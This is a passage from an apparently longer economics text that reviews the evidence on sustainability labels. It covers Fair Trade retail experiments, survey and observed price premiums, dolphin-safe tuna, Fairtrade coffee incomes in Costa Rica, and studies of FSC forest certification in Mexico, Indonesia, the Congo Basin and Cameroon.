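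| Experiment | Who vouched for the claim | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiscox and colleagues, eBay | Fair Trade's American labelling body | The same coffee with a "Premium Coffee" logo | Average price 16% higher |
| Hiscox and Smyth, ABC | The store | A rival brand without a sign, and earlier sales | About 10% more sales at the usual price (uncertain), 16 to 33% more with prices raised by 10 or 20% |
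| Hainmueller and Hiscox, Banana Republic | The clothing company | Stores without a sign | 14% more sales of a $130 suit, no detectable effect on $18 yoga pants or $12 T-shirts |

On eBay, the researchers sold 130 pairs of lots, each lot containing three one-pound bags. The two auctions in a pair ran at the same time, under the same seller's name and next to each other in the listings. Lots with the Fair Trade logo sold for $9.60 on average and the others for $8.28, a difference of 44 cents a pound. The Fair Trade lot sold for more in 62 percent of the pairs.

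Hiscox and colleagues report a premium of 23 percent, which is the average of the percentage premiums for each pair. This method overstates the premium when bids vary a lot. Suppose the Fair Trade lot sells for $12 and the other for $8 in one pair, and the prices are reversed in the next. The premiums are plus 50 and minus 33 percent, which average to plus 8, although both kinds of lot brought in the same total. The 16 percent in the table is based on total takings, which avoids this problem. Buyers also paid a flat shipping fee of eight or nine dollars, and the premium was about 8 percent of everything they paid.

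An auction price also depends on the keenest bidders rather than the typical shopper. Half the auctions attracted four bidders or fewer. About a third of bidders bid only on the Fair Trade lot of a pair, a third only on the other lot, and a third on both. This could be because some people care about Fair Trade and others want cheap coffee, but some bidders may just have missed the second listing.

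In the Manhattan experiment, sales surprisingly rose more when the signs came with higher prices. Hiscox and Smyth suggest that shoppers may have found the claim about fair working conditions more believable at a higher price, or may have taken the price as evidence of quality. They could not test which explanation was right because they could not raise the price of unlabelled goods. They also had no placebo sign, so any attractive sign might have had the same effect.

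Part of the explanation is that the store recorded sales in dollars, so a 10 percent price rise adds 10 percent to sales if shoppers buy the same number of candles. The towel figures also depend heavily on the adjustment for trends and seasons. The store sold $609 a week of the labelled brand before the test and $481 a week with the sign and a 20 percent higher price. But the brand's share of towel sales rose from 29 to 46 percent, because sales of its rival fell from $1,516 to $559 a week. With a single store, it is hard to tell how much of that fall was due to the sign.

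The Banana Republic experiment had a better design, with stores randomly assigned to a sign about fair working conditions, a sign about fashion or no sign. The fashion sign had no detectable effect on any of the products. Only buyers of the women's linen suit responded to the sign about working conditions, and the evidence for that is modest (p = 0.06). If the sign had no effect on three unrelated products, chance would produce a result this strong for at least one of them about one time in six.

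In both the outlet stores and the coffee price test, buyers of the more expensive product responded most. Hainmueller and Hiscox suspect that most outlet shoppers ignore any message that is not about price. But no experiment tracked individual customers, so it is unclear whether the buyers of the suit and the French Roast were richer, cared more about workers or paid more attention to signs.

An earlier test measured choices between identical goods more directly. Hiscox and Smyth recount that Kimeldorf and colleagues (2004) displayed two groups of identical athletic socks in a Michigan department store and labelled one group as made under good working conditions. At equal prices, 43 percent of customers bought the labelled socks, less than the half expected by chance. When the labelled socks cost more, about a quarter still bought them. Most customers apparently either missed the label or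 did not care about it, while a minority would pay extra.

### What people say they would pay

Surveys suggest far more support for labels than these experiments do. Researchers who pooled 173 papers on food labels found that consumers were willing to pay 29 percent more on average for products with sustainability labels, according to the trade-press report *Which sustainability-related labels are consumers willing to pay a premium for?* (Ingredients Network, 2025). Li and Kallas (2021) found almost the same average, 29.5 percent, across 80 studies. Much of this research relies on hypothetical questions, in which people choose between imaginary products or name a price without having to pay it.

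The averages cover very different labels. In the 173 papers, labels for animal welfare and geographic origin earned larger stated premiums than carbon labels. In *On the willingness to pay for food sustainability labelling* (2024), Piracci, Lamonaca and colleagues also found that stated premiums varied widely with the information on the label.

The effects of labels on observed purchases are less impressive. *A meta-analysis of the real-world impact of sustainability labeling on consumer choices* combines 49 studies of actual behaviour with about 150,000 participants. Labels increased sustainable choices by 0.31 standard deviations online but only 0.07 offline. This means that a randomly picked shopper who saw the labels would have made a more sustainable choice than one who did not about 59 percent of the time online and 52 percent offline, where 50 percent would mean no effect. These figures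 are not corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, so they are probably too high. They measure what people chose, not how much extra they paid, so they cannot be compared directly with the 29 percent.

Surveys about coffee allow a closer comparison. In one from 2006, cited by Hainmueller and colleagues, more than three quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more a pound for Fair Trade, and more than half said they would pay at least a dollar more. In the grocery experiment, the blend kept 70 percent of its sales after a dollar's increase, but ordinary coffees would have kept nearly as much, so most of those customers were not paying the extra dollar for Fair Trade. Only the French Roast kept clearly more of its sales than expected. The experiment tested only one price increase, so some buyers might have paid more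 than a dollar extra.

The simplest explanation for the gap is that survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, and a generous answer makes a good impression on the interviewer. A survey question also draws attention to the label, which a shopper may not notice. And shoppers can usually avoid a higher price by buying a similar product nearby, as some buyers of the blend seem to have done by switching to the Colombian.

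Some of the gap would remain even if everyone answered honestly, because an average doesn't show how much people differ. Suppose three of ten buyers would pay 80 percent extra for a label and the other seven would pay 5 percent. Their average is 27.5 percent, close to the survey results, yet a shop that charged everyone 10 percent extra would lose seven of its ten customers. A producer who plans to recover the cost of certification through the shelf price needs to know how many buyers would pay that price, which is hard to tell from the average.

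### Why a false label would sell as well

In all four of Hiscox's experiments, the goods with the label were no more ethical than the goods without it. The grocery chain's two coffees were Fair Trade certified whether or not their bins had the label, and so was every lot on eBay. The Manhattan store had letters from all four makers of its candles and towels stating that they met the same labour standards, and the choice of which brands got the sign was arbitrary. Banana Republic sold the same clothes in every store.

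This design is the right way to isolate the effect of a label, but the researchers measured how shoppers respond to a claim, not to the conduct behind it. If the grocery chain had put the Fair Trade label on uncertified coffee and shoppers had believed it, sales would have risen just as much. An undetected cheat therefore earns the full premium, as assumed in the compliance condition. Honest producers without a label can even lose sales when a competitor has one. According to Hiscox and Smyth, sales of the unlabelled towels fell by about a quarter when the other brand had both the sign and a higher price, although both brands met the standard.

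The experiments also provide little evidence on whether shoppers value independent certification. The signs in Manhattan and at Banana Republic were the sellers' own claims, and their estimated effects were about as large as that of the Fair Trade label in the grocery stores. But the goods and customers differed too much for a fair comparison, and no experiment tested a certified label against an uncertified claim on the same product.

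Etilé and Teyssier (2016), in *Signaling Corporate Social Responsibility*, made that comparison in a laboratory, where sellers could also choose how responsibly to produce. Participants traded virtual goods as buyers and sellers. Each seller set a price and decided how much to invest in social responsibility, which buyers could not see. The researchers then compared four versions of the market:

- Sellers had no label, so buyers saw only the price.
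- A third party guaranteed that every labelled good met a minimum level of investment.
- Sellers could label their goods freely, but there was some chance that buyers would learn of a false claim.
- Sellers could again label freely and risk exposure, but could also build up a reputation, as a brand does.

Only third-party certification increased investment and produced a separating equilibrium, in which responsible sellers use the label and others do not, so buyers can tell them apart. Buyers sometimes paid more for goods with the seller's own claim even though sellers had invested no more than before, which Etilé and Teyssier call a halo effect.

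The result for brands is less settled than that for certification. An earlier version of the paper (Etilé and Teyssier 2012) reported that brand reputation also separated responsible sellers from the rest, but that only certification clearly increased investment. Both versions therefore support the view that buyers' willingness to pay does not by itself make sellers behave better. The certified label worked in the laboratory because the rules of the game guaranteed that it was true, and no real certifier can guarantee that.

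## Market prices and how much of the premium reaches producers

A farmer considering certification needs to know what labelled goods sell for in ordinary trade and how much of the premium reaches the farm. Shop experiments measure neither, because they cover only a few products for a few weeks. Economists have studied both using supermarket sales records and the accounts of coffee mills and cooperatives.

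### Comparing like with like

The simplest way to estimate a price premium, subtracting the average price of unlabelled goods from that of labelled ones, can be misleading when the averages cover very different products. *Price Differences Between Organic and Conventional Products in E-Commerce* (Jafari, 2025) analyses a German dataset of the food and drink that six large online grocers offered between September 2019 and September 2020. The average organic product cost 18.14 euros and the average conventional one 23.78, which makes organic products look 24 percent cheaper. But these averages include both jam and bottles of alcohol priced at nearly 1,000 euros. When Jafari removed extreme prices and compared products within the same category, the organic ones cost about 5 percent more.

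Packs differ in size even within a category. Suppose a shop sells organic muesli in 375-gram packs for 3.15 euros and ordinary muesli in 500-gram packs for 3.00 euros. The organic muesli costs 5 percent more per pack but 40 percent more per kilogram. Small packs usually cost more per kilogram whatever is in them. If ordinary muesli in a 375-gram pack would sell for 2.50 euros, the organic premium for packs of the same size is 26 percent. Jafari had no data on pack sizes or brands, so the true German premium could be well above or below 5 percent.

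The usual remedy is a hedonic regression, which splits a product's price into the contributions of its attributes:

log(price) = a + b · organic + c · pack size + d · brand + e · shop + f · month + error

Here "organic" is 1 for organic products and 0 for others. Comparing thousands of products that share some attributes and differ in others lets us estimate how much each attribute adds to the price. If the estimate of b is 0.25, an organic product costs about 28 percent more than a conventional one of the same size and brand, in the same shop and month.

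A regression can adjust only for differences the data record, so b will include the price of any unrecorded difference in taste. Even a perfect estimate would not measure producers' gains, because organic crops need more labour and shippers must keep them apart from ordinary ones. Competition may push the premium down to these extra costs, which would leave organic farmers no better off than other farmers.

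### What organic food costs

Carlson and Jaenicke (2016), in *Changes in Retail Organic Price Premiums from 2004 to 2010*, applied this method to 17 products, using records from American households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which published the study, reports that premiums in 2010 ranged from 7 percent for spinach to 60 percent for salad mix among fresh produce, and from 22 percent for granola to 54 percent for canned beans among processed foods. The premium on eggs varied most over time, between 66 and 173 percent. *Estimating and Investigating Organic Premiums for Retail-Level Food Products*, which also uses seven years of household scanner data, found premiums of about 30 percent for bagged carrots, over 50 percent for coffee and over 70 percent for milk.

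These figures show what buyers of organic food paid. Most shoppers may not have bought the organic milk, so the average premium that shoppers are willing to pay could be far below 70 percent.

More recent figures on the organic premium seem to conflict. Gafarov, Gong and Hilscher (2025), in *Price Dynamics of Organic versus Conventional Fresh Produce*, found that organic produce in American shops became cheaper relative to conventional produce from 2017 on, apart from a brief rise after the start of the pandemic. According to FreshFruitPortal's *US organic price gap climbs up to 59 percent in 2026* (2026), the financial services company LendingTree reported that the gap had widened from 52.6 percent in 2025 to 59 percent in 2026. Both may be right, since Gafarov and colleagues' data end in 2023. They also weighted prices by revenue, so products with low sales have little effect on their result.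 Without such weights, a few items can change the average considerably, and LendingTree's average included organic Roma tomatoes at 134 percent above the conventional price.

Some claims earn no price premium. Penn State's *Are consumers willing to pay extra for local and organic food?* reports, based on supermarket data, that the average consumer would not pay more for local food and that most expected it to be cheaper. The research covered processed products such as milk and potato chips, and shoppers at a farmers' market might behave differently.

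### Dolphin-safe tuna

Labelled and unlabelled prices cannot be compared when every seller adopts a label at once, as happened with canned tuna in the United States. In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna often swim with dolphins, so crews set their nets around the dolphins to catch the tuna. Between 1960 and 1972 the American fleet killed an average of more than 100,000 dolphins a year. Television stations later broadcast a video of dolphins dying in the nets, and campaigners called for a boycott. In April 1990 the three largest canners announced they would sell only dolphin-safe tuna. The others soon followed, which left almost no unlabelled tuna for comparison.

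Teisl, Roe and Hicks (2002), in *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?*, measured the dolphin-safe label's effect on tuna purchases instead of a price premium. They used monthly sales from 3,000 supermarkets between April 1988 and December 1995 to calculate how shoppers divided their spending between canned tuna, other canned seafood, canned red meat and luncheon meat. Their model adjusts tuna's share for prices, advertising, news coverage, Lent, the December holidays and a long decline in tuna's popularity. They attributed the remaining change after April 1990 to the label, and the model fitted best when they assumed this effect built up over 18 months. Two earlier studies, with only 30 months of data after the label appeared, had found no effect.

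By the end of 1995, the label had raised tuna's share of this spending by 0.7 or 0.9 percentage points, depending on the version of the model. Teisl and colleagues describe this as roughly 1 percent, but their elasticities imply that tuna made up only about 19 percent of the spending, so tuna purchases rose by 4 or 5 percent. The gain was about as large as the loss in the three months after the video came out. Teisl and colleagues also estimated that the label was worth between half a cent and 1.3 cents a month to each household in September 1995, or about 6 to 15 million dollars a year nationwide.

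The study has no control group, so the model may count anything else that made tuna more popular in 1990 as an effect of the label. Teisl and colleagues also could not separate the effect of the words on the can from that of the canners' well-publicised change of policy. Crews that avoided dolphins caught smaller fish that were less suitable for canning, and this lower quality would have made the label's effect look smaller.

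### What Costa Rican coffee mills and farmers gained

Extra sales or higher shelf prices may benefit the shop, the importer or the farmer. The best evidence on farmers comes from coffee, because Costa Rica's coffee institute records what every mill buys and sells. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) combines these records with lists of certified producers. It follows 329 mills from 1999 to 2014, including 24 that held a Fairtrade certificate at some point.

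Dragusanu and colleagues compared each mill with itself before and after certification and subtracted the price movements that all mills shared. This removes lasting differences, such as better management at some mills, but the results could still be biased if mills joined just as their fortunes were changing, for example because a large buyer had offered them a contract. The researchers therefore checked whether sales, exports or prices in the preceding two years predicted which mills would join, and they did not. In interviews, cooperatives said that Fairtrade attracted producers who had trouble selling their coffee otherwise, which would make the label look less profitable than it is.

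Dragusanu and colleagues also tested the effect of certification using Fairtrade's minimum price. The minimum binds when the world price falls below it, which happened in nine of the sixteen years. If certification raises prices, certified mills should gain most in those years. They did gain, with export prices relative to other mills 7.5 cents a pound higher than in years when the minimum did not bind, against an average export price of 1.47 dollars. In the other years certified mills earned about 4 cents less than expected, though this could be due to chance. Dragusanu and colleagues take the shortfall as a sign that struggling mills join, and the 7.5 cents as the effect of the label. If certification itself caused the shortfall, the gain in low-price years would be only about 3 cents.

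A gain of 7.5 cents is small given that Fairtrade coffee sometimes sold for 60 cents more than the world price. For each cent by which the Fairtrade price exceeded the world price, certified mills' average export price rose by only 0.11 cents. Taken literally, this means they sold 11 percent of their eligible coffee on Fairtrade terms. The 0.11 estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 0.24, and errors in the data would tend to make it too low. Four cooperatives that the researchers interviewed in 2012 had sold 10, 40, 53 and 80 percent of the previous year's coffee as Fairtrade.

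Dragusanu and colleagues used household surveys from 2001 to 2009, when the minimum price was above the market price most of the time, to see who received the money. They compared incomes across districts where certified mills handled different shares of coffee exports. The last column of the table shows the effect of raising the certified share from zero to the average of 9 percent.

| Group | Share of coffee workforce | Average yearly income | Effect on income |
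|---|---|---|---|
| Farm owners | 33% | $2,432 | +2.2% |
| Unskilled workers, such as pickers | 61% | $1,592 | None detectable |
| Intermediaries and other non-farm workers | 6% | $4,047 | −2.6% |

Intermediaries lose because certified cooperatives mill and export coffee themselves. Their total loss was about a tenth of what farm owners gained, so most of the gain came from buyers abroad. Pickers gain nothing because the higher price goes to the cooperative, whose members own the farms and would have to choose to pay pickers more. Fairtrade therefore moved money from intermediaries, who are fairly well off, to farm owners, who are poorer, but not to pickers, who are the poorest. Cooperatives also spent some of the Fairtrade premium on schools and scholarships, but enrolment did not rise, and high-school enrolment among intermediaries' children fell by 7 percentage points.

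The income results are less certain than the price results. The survey included only 171 non-farm coffee workers, and in the main analysis the gain to farm owners is significant only at the 10 percent level. The estimates also cover only immediate effects, so they leave out any benefit from credit or lasting relationships with buyers.

The Rainforest Alliance, an environmental and labour scheme, certified seven of the mills at some point, and three were certified organic. These mills sold more coffee but at no higher price. The evidence is weak because there were so few mills, but it fits the schemes' rules, which, unlike Fairtrade's, do not set a price. American shoppers paid over 50 percent more for organic coffee, so a large premium in the shop does not necessarily reach the mill.

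### How free entry uses up the gain

Costa Rican mills received so little of the Fairtrade price because they could not sell most of their certified coffee as Fairtrade. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet argue in *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (2015) that Fairtrade's rules make this almost inevitable. Any cooperative that meets the standard may join, and nobody limits the total amount of certified coffee. By one estimate, eligible small farmers could supply seven times as much coffee as was sold under the label. Local certifiers earn a fee for each certificate, so they have no reason to turn applicants away.

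In their model, cooperatives keep joining as long as they expect to gain. Suppose each sells a share s of its crop under the label, earns an extra m per pound on that share, and pays c per pound to certify the whole crop. New cooperatives will join until, on average over good and bad years,

s · m = c

Any increase in m then attracts more certified coffee, which lowers s until the gain has disappeared.

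For example, suppose buyers want 300,000 pounds of labelled coffee a year and pay an extra 20 cents a pound for it. Each cooperative grows 100,000 pounds and pays $3,000, or 3 cents a pound, to certify its whole crop.

| Certified cooperatives | Share of crop sold under the label | Extra income each | Net gain each | Total paid to certifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | $20,000 | $17,000 | $9,000 |
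| 12 | 25% | $5,000 | $2,000 | $36,000 |
| 20 | 15% | $3,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| 30 | 10% | $2,000 | −$1,000 | $90,000 |

Buyers pay $60,000 extra in every row of the table. With three cooperatives, most of that money reaches the farmers, but with twenty, certification uses all of it. A higher premium per pound would help only for a while. If buyers paid 40 cents extra per pound for the same amount of coffee, cooperatives would gain again, but only until forty had joined.

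De Janvry and colleagues tested the model with the records of a large association of Central American coffee cooperatives from 1997 to 2009. The association often sold one part of a delivery as Fairtrade and the rest as ordinary coffee, which let the researchers compare prices for identical beans. This comparison removes the bias from unrecorded differences in quality, which hedonic regressions can only reduce. In 2001, the Fairtrade part of a split delivery earned 61 cents a pound more than the rest. Between 2005 and 2008, when the world price was mostly above the Fairtrade minimum, the difference was between 3 and 9 cents.

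All the association's coffee was certified, but the association never sold more than 28 percent of its coffee as Fairtrade in a year, and at the worst point of the coffee price crisis it sold only 13 percent that way. Spread over the whole crop, the premium averaged 4.4 cents a pound. Certification cost about 3 cents a pound from 2004, when producers began to pay for it. The net gain averaged 2.5 cents a pound over the whole period, but from 2005 to 2009 the association lost 1.2 cents a pound. For a typical grower, the average gain was 20 to 53 dollars a year, or about 1 percent of what the household consumed.

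The share sold as Fairtrade was lowest when the premium was highest, which de Janvry and colleagues take as evidence that new suppliers were entering the Fairtrade market. The same pattern would appear if importers bought less Fairtrade coffee when it cost twice the market price, which they may have done. But the researchers also surveyed Guatemala's cooperatives in 2011 and found that some independent ones had given up their certificates since 2006, all citing the cost. The model predicts such exits in years when the market price is above the Fairtrade minimum.

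The two coffee studies give very different figures for the cost of certification. In de Janvry and colleagues' data, three cents a pound comes to about $63 a year for a typical grower, whereas Dragusanu and colleagues found that Costa Rican cooperatives paid about $2 per member. Cooperative size may explain part of the difference, since a yearly fee of $4,000 comes to $2 each for 2,000 members and $63 each for 63 members. If the Costa Rican figure is typical, fees alone cannot cancel out the gain from certification, which Dragusanu and colleagues calculate at $50 to $124 a year per farmer. Cooperatives have other costs, however, since some run shops that must stop selling banned pesticides after certification. The evidence that most certified coffee is not sold as Fairtrade is therefore stronger than the evidence that farmers gain nothing.

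### What a premium says about the attribute

A price premium shows that some buyers believe a label and care about the attribute it certifies, but it does not measure how much of that attribute they get. Organic spinach and organic salad mix come under the same American rules, yet the premium was 7 percent for spinach and 60 percent for salad mix. Producers can also change their practices without earning a premium. Tuna canners all switched to dolphin-safe suppliers, and no price gap appeared because no rival was left selling tuna that was not dolphin-safe.

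For most labels, a premium is not evidence that producers comply, because producers who cheat undetected earn it too. Fairtrade is a partial exception because the price is part of what it certifies. De Janvry and colleagues used sales records to confirm that importers paid close to the required minimum. But the association sold so little on Fairtrade terms that farmers' incomes barely rose. This is a case of means-ends decoupling, in which people follow a rule but it does not achieve its purpose.

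How strongly producers are tempted to cheat depends partly on the average premium they earn across their whole certified crop. In the earlier compliance example, a producer who must follow the rules on the whole crop but sells only a quarter of it under the label would earn an average premium of 5 instead of 20. If auditors catch 10 percent of cheats a season, the highest compliance cost at which following the rules is still profitable falls from about 9.5 to about 2.4. Free entry can therefore weaken the incentive to comply even if shoppers pay as much as before. Finding out whether certified producers farm or log differently requires measurements in the fields and forests.

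## Field studies of whether certified farms and forests differ

A label can be accurate either because producers who were already careful sought certification or because careless ones changed to get it. Suppose half of a region's loggers have always spared young trees, and only they apply for certification. The label then correctly identifies timber from well-run forests, but it has not saved any trees. A buyer who only wants to avoid badly produced timber gets what she paid for, but one who hoped to improve forestry does not. To tell which has happened, researchers must estimate what certified producers would have done without the label.

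### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The table shows invented figures for the hectares of forest cleared each year in every 10,000.

| | Before certification | After certification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified forests | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| All uncertified forests | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Uncertified forests in similar places | 45 | 40 | −5 |

After certification, the certified forests lost 40 hectares less than the uncertified ones, but they had lost 60 hectares less before certification, so the label cannot have caused the gap. A method called difference-in-differences compares changes in clearing over time instead of levels. Clearing fell by 10 hectares in the certified forests and by 30 in the uncertified ones, which suggests that certification left clearing 20 hectares higher than it would otherwise have been.

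That answer is also wrong if many of the uncertified forests lie beside roads, where clearing slowed because farmers ran out of good land. To correct for this, researchers match each certified forest with an uncertified one at a similar altitude, slope and distance from town. Clearing in the matched forests fell by 5 hectares, so the best estimate is that certification saved 5 hectares.

The combined method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without certification. Researchers cannot test this directly, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the years before certification. The assumption fails if, for example, a company applies for a certificate in the same year that it hires a more careful manager.

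### Forest clearing in Mexico

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, followed 3,010 Mexican forests from 2001 to 2012, including 64 that held an FSC certificate at some point. They compared each forest with itself over time and with uncertified forests in the same part of the country that were similar in features such as size and altitude.

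The forests lost about 0.11 percent of their area a year. In the matched comparison, certified forests lost 0.03 percentage points a year more than expected, which could easily be due to chance. Judging by the standard error, the true effect could be between roughly a quarter less clearing and four fifths more. The study therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. Blackman and colleagues also looked for effects in particular regions, under one logging method and in single years, and found none. Clearing rose in the fourth year after certification and dropped in the fifth, just before the recertification audit. Managers may have cleared land early to finish before the audit, but this pattern could also be due to chance.

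FSC-certified and uncertified forests in Mexico differed in nearly every recorded characteristic, but not significantly in the share of land cleared. A buyer of Mexican timber could therefore infer very little about clearing from an FSC certificate.

One possible reason is that auditors asked for few changes in the forest. Blackman and two other co-authors had earlier read more than 1,000 correction requests that auditors issued to 35 Mexican forests. Most dealt with minor procedural matters, and they more often concerned social, economic or legal issues than the environment. If managers had little to correct beyond paperwork, they could meet the standard without clearing any less forest. Mexico may be unusual, since Newsom and Hewitt (2005) found that most requests to 129 certified forests in 21 countries required real changes in practice.

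Blackman and colleagues found only six earlier studies that tried to allow for careful producers being more likely to apply, and five were discouraging:

- In Sweden, certified owners broke the rules on valuable habitats no less often than others.
- Two master's theses found no reduction in deforestation in Peru and Cameroon.
- In Honduras, certified forests used gentler methods, yet fewer trees grew back.
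- In the Brazilian Amazon, certification had only minor effects, apparently because the best-run forests had applied.

Studies that made no such allowance were generally more favourable, as one would expect if well-run forests are more likely to apply.

### Slower clearing in Indonesia and the Congo Basin

The sixth study, *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015), found a benefit. It covers Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where four logging concessions (public forests leased to companies) obtained FSC certificates between 2005 and 2007. Miteva and colleagues matched 67 villages on certified concessions with 33 similar villages on uncertified ones. They measured the slowdown in clearing in each village by subtracting the forest cover lost between 2006 and 2008 from the loss between 2000 and 2006. The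 slowdown was 5 percentage points larger in villages on certified concessions.

This result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and even that probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because the 67 villages lie on the land of just four companies. A change of policy at one company could affect many villages at once.

Another problem with the calculation is that the formula as printed compares six years of forest loss with two. Suppose a certified village loses 2 points of forest cover every year and its match loses 1. The certified village's loss falls from 12 points in the first period to 4 in the second, a drop of 8, while its match's loss falls from 6 points to 2, a drop of 4. Under the formula, certification would appear to have saved 4 points, although neither village changed its behaviour. The published estimate may therefore partly reflect faster clearing in the certified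 villages from the start.

Certification also increased the area of forest around small interior gaps by about 4 square kilometres per village. Miteva and colleagues attribute these gaps to selective logging, in which crews cut individual trees and leave the rest.

A study in the Congo Basin found a much larger benefit, but from a legal requirement rather than a label. Forestry law there obliges companies to draw up a management plan, which many had not yet done. Tritsch, Le Velly and colleagues (2020), in *Do forest-management plans and FSC certification help avoid deforestation in the Congo Basin?*, compared concessions with and without an approved plan and found that deforestation between 2000 and 2010 was 74 percent lower in those with one. The effect took time to appear and was strongest around villages and near already cleared land. Tritsch and colleagues suggest that companies with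 a plan rotate their logging, which avoids overexploiting logged areas, and close old logging roads, which keeps out illegal loggers, hunters and farmers.

FSC also requires a management plan, so certification could in principle work the same way, but it adds less where the law already enforces planning.

### What satellites miss

Most of these studies measure tree cover using satellite images, which include the years before certification and cover uncertified forests too. Such images can show little about most of FSC's ten principles, such as whether crews wear helmets, whether an indigenous community agreed to the logging, or whether hunters have shot gorillas.

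Satellite data on deforestation can even miss damage to the trees themselves. Crews who drag logs carelessly may crush many young trees but leave enough tall ones standing that the satellite records no clearing. A certified company that trained its crews to avoid this would look no better in the data. Blackman and colleagues accept that certification in Mexico may have reduced such damage, which they could not measure. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the FSC standard as a whole, but better evidence against the claim that FSC slows tropical deforestation, an important aim when the organisation was founded.

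### FSC's rule on intact forest

In 2014, under pressure from Greenpeace and other campaigners, FSC's members voted to protect intact forest landscapes. These are unbroken tracts of at least 500 square kilometres in which satellites detect no human activity. From January 2017, the default rule required certified companies to preserve 80 percent of the intact forest left on their land. FSC loosened the rule slightly in 2018, and in 2021 it let companies in Russia and three African countries preserve only 50 or even 30 percent if they took other conservation measures.

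Isman and three co-authors studied the rule's effects in Canada, Russia, Brazil and the Congo Basin by comparing 58 concessions that held a certificate in 2013 with several hundred that did not. The table shows the average share of the intact forest standing in 2000 that each group lost per year.

| | 2000–2013 | 2013–2016 | 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified in 2013 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
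| Not certified in 2013 | 1.6% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

Before the vote, certified companies were destroying intact forest almost twice as fast as the others. Afterwards, their losses slowed while the other companies' losses accelerated. The rule seems to have reduced yearly losses by 2.0 percentage points in the first period after the vote and by 1.4 in the second. These estimates are adjusted for country and the age of the lease, and give more weight to concessions that had more intact forest.

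The data include only one rate from before the vote, so nobody can check whether certified and uncertified concessions had been following parallel trends. Most of the improvement came before the rule took effect. This could be because logging companies plan years ahead, but much of the estimated gain comes from a temporary jump in losses among uncertified concessions. Tree-cover loss inside the intact forests did not fall. Certified companies may have built fewer roads, since a new road can end a tract's intact status while removing few trees, but the study did not test this.

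Some companies may have avoided the rule by giving up FSC certification. The researchers compared concessions that were at least 30 percent intact forest with concessions that had none. In Russia, the certified share of the first group had fallen by 3 to 22 percentage points relative to the second by 2021. This is consistent with Fischer and Lyon's assumption that a stricter standard attracts fewer firms. But the two Russian groups had begun to diverge before the vote, and the effect is no longer significant when the comparison includes concessions with less intact forest. Across all countries, the researchers found no clear effect on certification in their main analysis.

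Other companies seem to have broken the rule and kept their certificates. Fifteen of the 58 concessions lost more than a fifth of their remaining intact forest between 2016 and 2020, and nine of those also exceeded the looser limit of 2018. The available audit reports for these nine list no major violation involving intact forest. The number of violations is uncertain because some of the 58 may have left FSC by then, and some of the losses may have occurred on uncertified parts of a concession.

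Auditors reported a major violation at one of the other six. They learned of the clear-cuts from documents and reports by campaign groups, not from forest visits or satellite images. The company kept its certificate by updating its plans and procedures, and did not have to compensate for the forest it had cut. The next year's audit found logging in other intact parts of the same concession. The company held the certificate while breaking the rule, which is an example of symbol-substance decoupling.

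### Logging before the auditor's first visit

Companies can also satisfy their auditors without improving anything, as *Three Essays on the Effectiveness of Voluntary Forest Certification* (Doremus, 2015) reports happened in Cameroon. The state leases forests to logging companies for thirty years. A company that will lose the forest when its lease ends has little reason to leave young trees for the next harvest, and the legal limits on felling them are easy to evade. FSC auditors therefore set a minimum size for felled trees, meant to leave enough of each species for the next harvest to be at least half as large as the current one.

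For species that regenerate poorly, this limit can be so costly that a company would rather leave FSC. Auditors then accept a less strict limit, and they judge the cost by how the company is logging when they first visit. A company felling many small trees at the time appears to have more to lose, so it can expect a looser limit.

Doremus examined records of all industrial logging in Cameroon from 2003 to 2009. She compared species at risk of dying out locally with abundant species, before and after auditors' visits. When an auditor first visited, the average size of the trees felled dropped by 7 percent for species that regenerate poorly, and by about 21 percent for those with the worst prospects. Companies also felled about 60 percent more trees in the forest under inspection. Their total production did not change, which suggests they moved logging there from their other forests. After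 certification, the trees companies felled were no larger than before the first visit.

If the normal size of felled trees is set at 100, it falls to 79 for the auditor's first visit and is back at 100 for the second, two or three years later. The auditor records a 27 percent improvement, although the company is logging just as it used to.

A company loses little profit if, for a while, it fells trees slightly larger or smaller than the most profitable size. A strict limit would force it far from that size, where each further change costs much more, so even a slightly looser limit is valuable. The company takes the initial loss only once but benefits from the looser limit for all five years of the certificate.

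The evidence comes from only five certified companies, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise, since tree sizes fell only for species that auditors wanted to protect. The companies made the changes that auditors asked for, but the forest was no better protected, which is a case of means-ends decoupling. A fixed limit for all forests would have removed the reason to distort, but it would also have driven some companies out of the scheme. Researchers can be misled in the same way as the auditors. If they use the year of the first visit as the "before" year in a difference-in-differences comparison, they will find that certification works.

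### Villagers, farmers and pesticide residues

FSC also promises benefits for people who live near certified forests. Auditors can easily verify that a company has built a road or paid for patrols against poachers, but it is harder to tell whether villagers are better off. In a second study, Doremus compared households on either side of a certified forest's border in the Republic of Congo. On the certified side, the company had built a road that let traders carry away meat and starchy crops, and its patrols restricted hunting. Households there ate a third less animal protein. Farming families spent some of their wealth on better houses, but indigenous families switched to a staple food with fewer calories.

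Miteva and colleagues found the opposite in Kalimantan. In 2008, certified villages had fewer malnourished people than matched villages, a difference of about two people for every three villages. They also moved away from firewood as their main fuel and reported less respiratory illness. But the malnutrition figures cover a single period, so some of the difference may have existed before certification, and the health data come from village leaders, not medical examinations. Neither result is a safe guide to certified forests in general, because a new road may give villagers access to a clinic in one country but take food out of villages in another.

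Studies of certified farms also have to separate the changes certification causes from differences that existed before the farms were certified. Dragusanu and colleagues did this for Costa Rican coffee and found only small gains for farm owners.

Laboratories can check part of the organic claim directly by testing food for pesticide residues. Official tests in the European Union detect residues in a much smaller share of organic samples than of conventional ones. This is good evidence that the organic label gives buyers some accurate information about what they eat. It does not show how much certification changed farming, because residue tests cannot distinguish farmers who stopped spraying to earn the label from those who never sprayed.

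## Studies of auditors paid by those they inspect

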